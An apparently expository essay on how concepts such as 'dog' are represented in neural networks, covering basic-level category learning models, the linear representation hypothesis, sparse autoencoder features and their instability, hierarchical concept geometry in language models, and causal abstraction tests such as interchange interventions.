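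For nested categories, Saxe and colleagues measure coherence by the singular value itself, which always favours the superordinate level in an ordinary taxonomy. They suggest three ways to reconcile this with the human preference for basic names, two of which are that naming starts late, after children have learned the broad distinctions, and that people use some names more often than others. But Saxe and colleagues note that basic categories are often learned first even in laboratory experiments that control frequency closely.

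Their third suggestion is that the similarities in the world may be structured differently. If the basic categories within a superordinate category have negative similarity, meaning that they tend to have opposite features, the basic distinctions get larger singular values. In the invented world, changing the similarity between a dog and a bird from 1 to −1 swaps the first two values in the table.

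In a balanced taxonomy like this one, the basic distinction comes first only if a dog is less similar to a bird than to a car, which seems unlikely. Giving each basic category more features of its own doesn't reverse the order, because those features help separate animals from vehicles as well as dogs from birds. With 100 such features per category instead of three, s² would be 205 for the superordinate distinction and 201 for the basic one.

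The first two suggestions are more convincing, especially together. In the mathematical model, each item appears with all its features every time, so a poodle is paired with "animal" as often as with "dog". In Rogers and McClelland's example, names come later and the poodle is paired with "dog" more often. The network can therefore learn the broad distinction first and still learn the basic name faster. But this explanation depends on how people use words as well as on the features of dogs.

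### Training a vision network on basic-level labels

Wang and Cottrell tested whether learning basic categories first helps a vision model learn narrower ones. They used AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, and a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. They chose 308 basic categories with help from online workers and settled disagreements themselves. They trained the network on these categories and then on the original 1,000 labels, which included 118 kinds of dog. In the second stage, the final-layer weights for each kind of dog started as a copy of the weights for "dog".

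They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five highest scores.

| First stage of training | Accuracy on 1,000 labels |
|---|---|
| None | 80.13% |
| The same 1,000 labels | 81.16% |
| 305 randomly chosen categories | 81.17% |
| 308 basic categories, without copying the final-layer weights | 81.48% |
| 308 basic categories, with the final-layer weights copied | 82.14% |

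Simply training the network for longer produced about half of the two-point gain. The fairest comparison is between the basic categories without copied weights and the random categories, which differed by only 0.31 points. Copying the weights added another 0.66 points, but the random categories had no equivalent step. Wang and Cottrell didn't try superordinate categories such as "animal", so we can't conclude that the basic level is the best place to start. But their results show that a modeller's choice of labels can affect what a network learns later, which makes it harder to tell whether a preference for some level comes from the pictures or the labels.

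### How far the models generalise

The mathematical model is linear, so it can only add up weighted inputs, which is far too simple for recognising a dog in a photograph. However, Rumelhart's network is nonlinear and separates categories in the same order, so the simpler model seems to capture why that order arises. Saxe and colleagues list dementia in damaged networks among the things their model cannot explain. The mathematics therefore supports the account of learning, while the explanation of the reversal in patients still rests on simulations.

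The solution also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, so a poodle looks no more like a terrier than like a boat. In the supplement to their paper, Saxe and colleagues extend the result to some inputs that resemble one another, and to networks with more layers. They also say the solution doesn't describe a network that already has substantial knowledge when training begins. This matters for large models, which developers often train further after a long first stage.

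A second objection is that modellers wrote the training data by hand. They decided that canaries sing and that birds form a group, so it's not surprising that the network found the group. Saxe and colleagues partly answer this with data from a random process like evolution, in which features pass down a branching tree and occasionally change. The process still assumes a tree, but nobody chooses which features each item has. In *Extending the Rogers and McClelland Model of Semantic Cognition*, Gureckis reports recreating several of the original results from raw image pixels.

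The modeller also supplies the labels. This doesn't undermine the finding about the order in which the network separates things, because that order doesn't depend on names. It is a stronger objection to the finding about the preference for "dog", because the modeller decides which names exist and how often each one occurs. The network explains why one of three available names is easier to learn, but not how a language came to have those three.

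Researchers have done little direct testing of this kind on large models. Sawyer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had found no earlier work on the basic level in language models or vision-language models. Their own test recorded only the answers of two finished models. To test Rogers and McClelland's explanation, researchers could compare copies of a model saved at different stages of training and see whether the model separates animals from vehicles before it separates dogs from birds. They could also add noise to a finished model's activations and see whether it stops using "dog" correctly before it stops using "animal" correctly.

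### What the network grounds

For the small networks, modellers can explain the concept-level pattern by deriving the order of learning from the weights and the data, and the preference for basic names from the clusters and the use of words. Kime was right, against Lakoff, that no unit has to stand for the basic level. But the units still explain the pattern, so the concept level can be linked to the unit level without each concept matching a particular unit.

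The explanation also covers exceptions, so it does more than redescribe the preference. The same regions that give "dog" its advantage also predict when it will lose it. Frequent experience can cause other exceptions. If modellers present dogs eight times as often as other land animals, the network goes through a stage of calling goats "dog", much as young children do.

The grounding is less complete in people. Semantic dementia damages the front of the temporal lobes, where Rogers and Patterson think the brain combines information from the different senses and from language. That is a plausible location for the semantic units, but nobody has measured regions for "dog" and "animal" there and shown that they shrink or shift as the theory requires. The amount of noise in the simulation also has no fixed relation to the amount of damage in a patient.

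If the explanation applies to brains, researchers should look for relations between patterns of activity rather than for particular neurons. Saxe and colleagues show that two linear networks trained from small random weights can have very different units but nearly identical similarities between their patterns. This is a case of multiple realisation, and it may help to explain why similar relations appear in the brains of different people, and even in those of people and monkeys. The similarities match only if the networks solve the task with the smallest possible weights. Networks that start from large random weights can give the same answers but have different similarities between their patterns.

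The concept "dog" is not grounded in these networks. One input unit stands for "poodle" and another for "robin", so each item arrives already identified and the network never has to recognise anything. The output unit for "dog" refers to dogs only because someone gave it that name, as with the groups in the four-state system. A vision model does start from pictures of dogs, but its hidden units have no names, so researchers have to work out which parts of its activity, if any, correspond to the concept.

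## What counts as a concept inside an artificial network

A researcher looking for the concept "dog" inside a trained network first has to decide what would count as finding it. The concept could be a single unit, a direction in activation space, a region or curved shape in that space, or the set of inputs that produce a certain response. The same network might contain "dog" in one of these senses but not in another.

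Single units are the easiest candidates to check. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, gave the Pythia language models 400 sentences about a concept such as "dog" and 1,000 about other concepts. They called a unit an "expert" for the concept if its activation alone separated the two groups of sentences well enough. In the largest model, 42% of the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal", compared with less than 9% in two baselines. This suggests that the units carry information about the hierarchy, though sentences about dogs may often mention animals too. But a unit that is an expert for all five concepts doesn't represent any one of them alone.

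Many units also respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to each other, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are present at a time, the network can keep them distinct even though each unit helps represent many of them. Researchers have therefore mostly looked for features in directions instead of individual units.

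### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis says that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In its usual form, an activation vector x is approximately a sum

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a fixed direction for one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in the present input.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit Lewis Smith with distinguishing two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version is that all the features a network uses are directions, and the weak version is that some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but nothing clearly refutes the weak one, because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample isn't one of the features they meant.

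Lee and colleagues propose a version that researchers can test. It specifies a model, a place in the model, a feature and a collection of inputs. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights W and constant b satisfy

average over inputs of ℓ(Wx + b, y) ≤ ε

where y is the correct value of the feature, ℓ measures the error and ε is the largest error allowed. For "dog", this could mean that one weighted sum of a layer's activations identifies the dogs in a given set of photographs with at most 5% of answers wrong. This shows only that the information is decodable. To show that the model uses it, researchers also have to change the representation and obtain the matching change in the output.

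There is good evidence for many particular directions. When researchers amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, it wrote about the bridge. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, researchers first tried to decode whether pieces were black or white, but their linear decoders were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the decoders distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's, which suggests that the network had encoded the board relative to the current player rather than by color. A failure to decode "dog" could similarly mean that the network draws a slightly different distinction.

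Other features have more complicated shapes. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, with day n near the point (cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)). A single direction can't represent this circle, because the first and last days would be far apart on a line. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) argues that such cases needn't refute the hypothesis, because "linear" can mean that features add together and grow stronger by scaling, even if each occupies several dimensions. A circle fits this definition if each point on it keeps its meaning when scaled up or down. This argument doesn't cover an older type of network that stores positions in a sequence as concentric shells, because there the distance from the centre matters.

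Linear representation also seems to depend on the training text. In two models that Lee and colleagues discuss, relations between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, were linear, but those between rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive, were not. The mathematical arguments for linearity concern the last layer, but experimenters usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

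### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A linear decoder can only find a feature that researchers already have in mind. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told what to find. Researchers first run the network on a large amount of text or many images and record one layer's activation vectors. The autoencoder then processes each vector x in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

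x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f has one entry per feature, and most entries are zero. It is usually much longer than x. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so the second step multiplies each active feature's direction by its entry in f and adds the results. The sum, x̂, should be close to x.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

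The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activation, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features for each input, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. A common variant, called TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. Neither version is trained to make features match human categories or affect what the network does next.

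The features are numbered directions without names. To name one, a person or a language model reads examples that activate it and describes what they have in common. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to explain a feature based on texts that activated it to varying degrees. A common test of an explanation is whether a reader can use it to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

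Anthropic distinguishes two ways a feature's label can be right. A feature is specific if the concept is usually present when the feature fires, and sensitive if the feature usually fires when the concept is present. Reading examples that activate the feature tests only its specificity. Anthropic also used Claude to find texts about a concept, whether or not the feature fired on them, and found that the features did not perfectly match their labels and that several features might together cover one broad topic.

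### Who names the axes?

Philosophers debated a similar labelling problem before sparse autoencoders were in use. In the 1980s Paul Churchland, drawing partly on Pellionisz and Llinás's tensor theory, proposed that a concept is a position or region in a brain's or network's activity space. On this view, called state-space semantics, concepts that lie close together have similar meanings.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what gives the axes of such a space their meaning. If one axis stands for "furry" and another for "barks", the theory explains "dog" in terms of two other concepts and leaves those unexplained. If the axes stand only for the firing of particular neurons, two people have no axes in common, and it is unclear how we could say they have similar concepts of a dog.

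Churchland replied that we can compare the distances between points and ignore the axes. This is possible even when the units differ, as in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks. But distances don't determine what the points stand for. In the invented world of eight kinds, swapping the two breeds of dog with the two kinds of bird would leave every distance the same. Something outside the space, such as which pictures produce which patterns, has to distinguish dogs from birds.

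Labelled features have this connection with inputs, so they partly answer Fodor and Lepore. But the person or model writing the label already understands the examples and can read more into them than the feature detects. A feature that responds to the letters "d-o-g" and another that responds to any discussion of dogs could both get the label "dog".

A plausible label for a feature is weak evidence that the network has learned a concept. As a control experiment in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with random weights. The network had learned nothing, but explanations of its features could still score highly on an automatic test, because text has patterns and even a random network passes some of them on.

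### How "dog" splits or falls silent

An autoencoder with more features often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a "dog" feature may be replaced by one feature for each breed. In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but stops firing for some of the things it should cover, so the "dog" feature does not fire when the "poodle" feature does.

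A network with two units shows why. Suppose poodles produce the activation vector (2, 1) and terriers (2, −1), so the breeds share the first number and differ in the second. If the autoencoder has only one feature, the best direction is (1, 0), which fires at 2 for both breeds and is in effect a "dog" feature. The table gives the loss for a poodle with this feature and with two other sets of features, at λ = 0.1.

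| Features that fire for the poodle | Squared error | Total activation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog", direction (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| "Dog" and "poodle-like", direction (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 0.3 |
| "Poodle", direction (0.89, 0.45) | 0 | 2.24 | 0.22 |

With room for two features, the autoencoder does best with one for poodles and one for terriers, leaving none for "dog". Adding a third feature doesn't change this. The autoencoder could then use one feature for "dog" and one for what distinguishes each breed, but the penalty would be higher than if it used a single feature for each whole animal.

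If mongrels at (2, 0) replace the terriers, the pair of features with the lowest penalty is "dog", which fires at 2 for mongrels, and "poodle", which fires at 2.24 for poodles. "Dog" no longer fires for poodles. Anyone who read only the examples that activate it would see a dog every time and call it "dog". The label would be specific but not sensitive, and a researcher who relied on the feature to detect dogs would miss every poodle. The feature misses poodles because of the autoencoder's penalty. The network still represents them as dogs, since their activation vectors have the same first coordinate, 2, as the mongrels'.

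Matryoshka autoencoders are designed to reduce this problem. They arrange the features in order and train several nested dictionaries at once. The first few features must reconstruct the input by themselves, and so must each larger group that includes them. Suppose that in the example the first group contains only "dog". If "dog" doesn't fire for poodles, the squared error for that group is 2² + 1² = 5, but if it fires at 2, the error is only 1. This difference far outweighs the saving of about 0.08 from absorption, so "dog" keeps firing for poodles and the second feature adds what is special about them.

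Nesting encourages broad features to come first, but it doesn't identify a basic level. Researchers choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, and a different choice could make "animal" or "poodle" the first category to get its own feature. An ordinary autoencoder doesn't find a basic level either. Unlike category utility, its loss has no penalty for the number of categories, and researchers fix the number of features before training.

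### No unique set of features

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would recover the network's true features. Leask and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find what they call canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. They trained eight autoencoders, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2.

The researchers first moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some, such as one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the smaller autoencoder and generally improved its reconstructions, so the smaller set was incomplete. Others mostly repeated information the smaller autoencoder already had, and helped only if the researchers removed the overlapping features from it.

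Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a large autoencoder to see whether these would break down into parts, and many did. A feature for Albert Einstein became a combination of features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. GPT-4o-mini, given descriptions of the parts, picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the breakdown was far from exact.

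A larger dictionary may therefore both split broad categories into narrow ones and combine simpler features. If a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, six features are enough. An autoencoder with nine can assign one to each coloured shape, such as "blue square", and then needs only one active feature per input instead of two. Similarly, a "poodle" feature in a large dictionary could be a combination that the autoencoder learned because it reduces the number of active features, even if the network has no separate representation of poodles. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

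Even autoencoders of the same size learn partly different features. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 on the same layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if some feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With ten times as much training data, the share of these rarely reappearing features levelled off at about 8%.

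The unstable features more often responded to surface details such as capital letters or fragments of words. Removing stable features also had a much larger effect on the reconstruction and on the model's predictions than removing unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they fire.

The individual unstable features changed from run to run, but they tended to lie in the same subspace (a lower-dimensional part of activation space). Suppose a network uses a whole plane. One autoencoder could cover it with three directions 120° apart, since adding positive amounts of these can reach any point. Another could use the same three directions rotated by 60°. Each feature would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so none would count as reappearing, even though both sets describe the same plane.

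Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in GPT-2. If a "dog" feature is unstable in some network, researchers should check whether the subspace around it recurs before concluding that the network has no concept of a dog.

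Some designs are more stable. One variant trains nested groups of features to reconstruct the input, much as Matryoshka autoencoders do, and only 3% of its features were unstable. It explained 87.6% of the variation in the activity, slightly less than the standard version's 89.2%. Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable dictionary by pooling the features that recurred most often across runs. But a feature could recur in every run without matching a human category.

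### The geometry of "animal" and "dog"

Other researchers start with a hierarchy of human concepts and look for a matching geometric structure in the network. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) represents a category such as "animal" by a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. Moving along this vector should make the model more likely to produce animal words without affecting unrelated concepts. The paper represents a group of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, as a shape with one corner for each.

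The hierarchy then puts a condition on the vectors. Making a concept more specific shouldn't change how strongly the broader concept applies, so the step from parent to child should be at right angles to the parent:

(v_dog − v_animal) · v_animal = 0

For example, "animal" could be (2, 0, 0), "dog" (2, 1.5, 0) and "poodle" (2, 1.5, 1). The first number is the same for all three, so a poodle is as much an animal as any other animal is. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) applies the same condition to recognising images.

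Park and colleagues tested this on the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3, using more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The right angles appeared roughly as predicted, but disappeared when the researchers paired each concept with a wrong parent.

This comparison is less informative than it looks. Two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Subtracting one from the other gives a vector that points partly away from the one subtracted, so the wrong pairs were bound to fail. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles and shapes also appear "practically everywhere", including where they should not.

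The condition can hold even when the vectors in a category are unrelated. Suppose "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cow" are vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and "animal" is their average. The dot product of "dog" and "animal" is then 1/4, and so is the dot product of "animal" with itself, so (v_dog − v_animal) · v_animal is exactly 0, as the condition requires. Park and colleagues' method is more elaborate than taking an average, but it also estimates each category's vector from the words that belong to it.

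Nava and Wyart (2026) give a different reason for caution in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They assumed only that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy appear near each other in text more often, as they do on average. From this they proved that the main directions in a simple word-embedding model, which gives each word a vector based on its neighbours, should separate broad categories first and narrower ones later. Among words for living things, one direction separates plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Gemma's word vectors showed a similar arrangement, and vectors built from the co-occurrence formula alone approximately reproduced Park and colleagues' right angles.

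The vectors therefore encode the hierarchy, but a model doesn't need a special mechanism for reasoning about categories to produce it. As in Saxe and colleagues' networks, the broadest distinctions come first, so "dog" has no special place in this geometry. The geometry also describes vectors for single words at the model's output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle names such as "Babe Ruth", which a model processes as several pieces. It instead tries to predict a category from the activity that a member of the category produces in an earlier layer.

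### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of activation vectors that its inputs produce. A feature corresponds to the set of vectors that make it fire. Whether a network has learned "dog" then depends on how well the two sets match, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish three standards for a match.

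Suppose that a feature space has a single dimension, with cats at 1, dogs from 2 to 3 and horses at 5.

- A feature detects "dog" if it fires for all dogs, whatever else it fires for. One that fires above 1.5 does this, but it fires for horses too.
- Features separate "dog" if they also exclude everything else in the data. No single cut-off can do this, because dogs lie between cats and horses. But if a second feature fires below 4, both features are active together only for dogs.
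- Features approximate "dog" if they also exclude things that weren't in the data. The pair above would accept a goat at 3.8, so the boundaries would have to be closer to 2 and 3.

By these standards, requiring one feature per concept can be too strict. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single feature of the ordinary kind can separate a concept only if a flat boundary can divide it from everything else. Several features together can enclose a concept surrounded by others. In one test on artificial two-dimensional data, the best single feature scored 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, and a group of four scored 0.85. But such a group cannot closely approximate a concept with a hole or a dent in it, because the region where all its features fire never has either.

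In this framework, splitting means that several narrow sets with little overlap cover the same inputs as one broad set. Absorption means that the set for "animal" or "dog" leaves out some inputs it should contain. Zhang and colleagues also find that searching from a concept to its features can give a different answer than searching from features to a concept. The features that best match "dog" may match "wolf" even better, particularly if the two categories overlap. A researcher who starts with the concept would then report finding "dog", while one who starts with the features would label them "wolf".

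Treating a concept as the set of inputs it covers lets researchers measure how well they have found it in a network, but it doesn't let them distinguish concepts that happen to cover the same inputs. If every dog in the data is on a lawn and nothing else is, "dog" and "animal on a lawn" are the same set. Approximating a concept with a set of examples helps only if researchers can say how the concept applies to new cases, and for that they must already know more about "dog" than they can learn from the examples.

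### Model clusters and human categories

Researchers can also use an algorithm to cluster a model's vectors and then compare the clusters with the categories people use. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) did this for more than 40 language models, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, several of them by Rosch. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models' agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55 in the best layer. BERT, a small model from 2018, reached 0.60 and matched or outperformed models a hundred times its size.

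The models matched people's judgments less well on which members of a category are typical. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category, and for most models the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2.

They conclude that models compress information more aggressively than people do. Their score adds two quantities, the information needed to specify an item's cluster and the spread of the vectors within clusters. The models' clusters scored better than human categories. This is unsurprising, because the clustering algorithm chooses groups that keep that spread small, while people didn't base their categories on a model's activations. The weak match between models and people on typicality is better evidence that they differ.

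How closely a model matches human judgements depends on how researchers measure similarity. Fedzechkina and colleagues compared models with people's ratings of word similarity. The distance between word vectors correlated with the ratings at no more than 0.25, but the overlap between expert units reached 0.79, close to the 0.84 agreement among people. The experiments addressed different questions using different models, so their results don't contradict each other. But a poor match between one set of vectors and human judgements doesn't establish that the model lacks the human distinction.

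Shani and colleagues' test also can't reveal a preferred, or "basic", category level, because they took the number of clusters from the human data. To look for a basic level, researchers would have to vary the number of clusters and check whether the match with human categories peaks at "dog" rather than "animal" or "poodle", without using the human categories to choose the answer.

### Are networks built from features?

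If the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is true and every feature also has a simple meaning, researchers could in principle explain a whole network by listing its features and how they interact. Smith accepts the weak version but doubts this larger picture.

One of Smith's objections is that there may be no natural list of simple concepts. It is unclear whether "dog" is simple or a compound of breeds, and whether a network should have separate features for "dog" and "greyhound". The results on splitting support this objection, because whether the two get separate features depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. A defender could reply that the network has a definite set of features and that autoencoders are bad at finding it. Absorption is indeed a failure of the autoencoder, but the defender still needs a way to identify the true set without relying on autoencoders.

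Another objection is that a feature's meaning may depend on its role in a calculation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter doesn't stand for anything in the program's input. Networks may have similar internal variables, and someone who reads only the inputs that activate such a variable would find it meaningless or mislabel it.

Smith also argues, following Dennett, that a system can know something without storing it as a separate item. A chess program may choose a move because a long search favoured it, even though no single internal state represents the reason. This affects how we interpret gaps in a catalogue of features. Anthropic extracted 13 million features from one model and found some for San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for small coffee shops there, although the model could answer questions about them. Anthropic suggested that the missing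 features exist but are too rare to find. On Smith's view, some of this knowledge may never have had its own features.

The evidence so far doesn't decide between these explanations, because an autoencoder gives the same result when a feature is too rare to find as when it doesn't exist. Defenders of the strong claim have the burden of proof, since it covers every feature a network uses, and the known exceptions already force them to accept circles and other shapes as features. A much weaker claim is enough to explain how a particular model recognised a poodle, namely that some layer of that model has a direction, subspace or group of features that reliably separates dogs from other things, and that the later layers depend on it.

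## Testing whether a network carries out a concept-level account

Even if later layers depend on a direction for "dog", we still need to find out how the network uses it. The account "It recognised a dog, so it answered that the animal cannot fly" describes one state leading to another. To test such an account, researchers write it as a small causal model and check whether interventions on the network have the effects the model predicts. If they do, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network. This test ties a concept-level account to particular neural states by experiment, as grounding seems to require, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any account can pass it if researchers are free to match the two levels however they like.

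### Swapping a category between two pictures

Suppose a network looks at a photograph of an animal and answers three questions: what it is, whether it can fly, and what colour it is. A simple concept-level account of the first two answers is

picture → basic category → name and "can it fly?"

with the colour worked out separately. On a rival account, the network gets the name from one set of cues and the answer about flying from another, such as visible wings, and has no category state that both answers share. Both accounts could fit the network's ordinary answers perfectly.

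The accounts predict different results if only the category is changed. To test this, a researcher runs the network on a white bird and records the activations that supposedly hold the category. The researcher then runs it on a brown dog and, partway through, overwrites the same activations with the recorded ones. If the first account is right, the network should now answer "bird", "yes" and "brown". If only the name changes, those activations are not a category state that both answers share. If the colour changes too, the researcher has copied more than the category. The colour question is needed because copying the whole layer would turn the rest of the run into the bird run, which would change the first two answers in any network.

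Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's prediction.

### The definition in symbols

Beckers and Halpern set out the general theory in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), and Geiger and various colleagues later applied it to neural networks. Let N be the network and A the high-level model. A function τ translates states of N into states of A, so it might translate a certain activation vector as "category = dog". A second function, ω, translates each permitted intervention I on the network into an intervention on A. Then A is an abstraction of N if, for every input x and every permitted I,

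τ(N_I(x)) = A_ω(I)(τ(x))

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input, make the matching intervention on the small model and run that model. The two results have to match. Closure of a grouping is a similar requirement, but it concerns only how a system behaves without intervention.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the equation does not specify where in the network the category is. Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction locates it by dividing the network's units into separate groups, one for each variable in A, possibly with some units left over. The function τ must then compute each variable from its own group alone.

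In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) bring many interpretability methods into this framework, including circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and activation steering. Problems with the framework therefore matter for these methods as well as for experiments that swap activations.

### Concepts spread over several units

A network can carry out the account above without giving the category any units of its own. Suppose that one layer has two units, with these activations:

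- brown dog (0, −2) and white dog (−2, 0)
- brown bird (2, 0) and white bird (0, 2)

Later layers add the two activations. If the sum is positive, the network outputs "bird" and "can fly", and if it is negative, "dog" and "cannot fly". They also subtract the first activation from the second. If the difference is positive, the network outputs "white", and if it is negative, "brown". The table shows what happens when we copy activity from the run on the white bird into the run on the brown dog.

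| Activity copied | Result | Name | Can it fly? | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | (0, −2) | dog | no | brown |
| Second unit | (0, 2) | bird | yes | white |
| Category direction | (2, 0) | bird | yes | brown |

Only the last row matches the prediction. To copy along the category direction, we first rotate the axes by 45°, which gives the new coordinates

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and y₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

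where h₁ and h₂ are the units' activations. The category depends only on y₁ and the colour only on y₂. We replace the dog's y₁ with the bird's, keep its y₂, and rotate back. With four pictures, there are 16 ways to choose one to copy from and one to copy into. Copying either unit gives the right answers in only four of these, when both pictures are of the same kind, so its accuracy is 25% (if we count ties as errors). Copying y₁ is right all 16 times.

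The alignment map is the function that says which part of the network's activity stands for which high-level variable. Here it consists of the rotation and the assignment of y₁ to the category and y₂ to the colour. In a layer with thousands of units, nobody could find the right rotation by hand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search to learn it. Each swap replaces the activation vector h_base with

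ĥ = R⁻¹(D R h_source + (1 − D) R h_base)

where R is the rotation, D keeps the coordinates assigned to the category and sets the others to zero, and 1 − D does the opposite. The network's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only R, so as to raise the probability that the network gives the answer A predicts after each swap. The researchers then measure accuracy on new swaps.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first tried this on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. A small network learned the task perfectly, and the search found a rotation with 100% interchange-intervention accuracy for both intermediate results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in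 *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, report that no alignment with separate groups of units had worked for this network. The rotation therefore revealed structure that a search through the units would have missed.

In the second experiment, a language model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word. The high-level model had one variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". Accuracy was again 100%. But Geiger, Wu and colleagues could split the supposed entailment state into two parts that each recorded only the identity of one word, so the model had stored the pair of words rather than the relation between them. In the first task, by contrast, they could not split the states for "same" and "different" into states for the individual objects. A perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee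 that the network represents the high-level variable at the point tested.

Researchers still use the method on larger models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), for example, uses it to study how a Llama language model does arithmetic with cyclic concepts.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

A rotation is a very limited kind of map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter and colleagues ask what happens if the alignment map can be any function that pairs each activation vector with exactly one set of new coordinates. They make five assumptions.

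1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could number them in a list, even an endless one. This is true of texts and of digital photographs.
2. Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that would lead the network to give it.
4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
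5. The network solves the task.

Given these, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network, and every swap between runs comes out as the algorithm predicts.

The proof uses the fact that the inputs are countable and the real numbers are not, so there are always enough real numbers to give each input a different one. The map first gives each activation vector that can occur in a layer a code in which every coordinate identifies the vector by itself. In the two-unit example, the brown dog might become (17, 17) and the white bird (42, 42). A lookup table attached to the first coordinate then translates 17 as "dog" and 42 as "bird".

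We copy the first coordinate from the bird to the dog, which gives (42, 17). No picture has this code, so we can choose which activation vector the map pairs it with. Since 42 gives the category and 17 gives everything else, the algorithm should answer "bird", "yes" and "brown". By the third assumption, some activation vector makes the network give these answers. Uncountably many do, so we can pair (42, 17) with one that is not yet in use. The proof does the same for every combination of codes in every layer.

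The swap works because whoever built the map used the algorithm to build it. It would work just as well with an absurd algorithm. Let P be true if exactly one of "the animal is a bird" and "the top left pixel is bright" is true, and let Q be true if that pixel is bright. The animal is then a bird if exactly one of P and Q is true. This algorithm always gives the right name, and the theorem applies to it as much as to the sensible account. With an unrestricted test, we could not tell which of the two the network carries out.

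The conclusion covers only algorithms that give the right answers and fit inside the network, though it is often shortened to "any network matches any algorithm". The second assumption fails for networks that map different inputs to the same activations, and the third fails for networks whose final layers can never produce certain answers. These exceptions do little to limit the conclusion. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the usual design for language models, almost certainly satisfy the second assumption before training if their activations are exact real numbers. They also found no violations in the small networks they tested.

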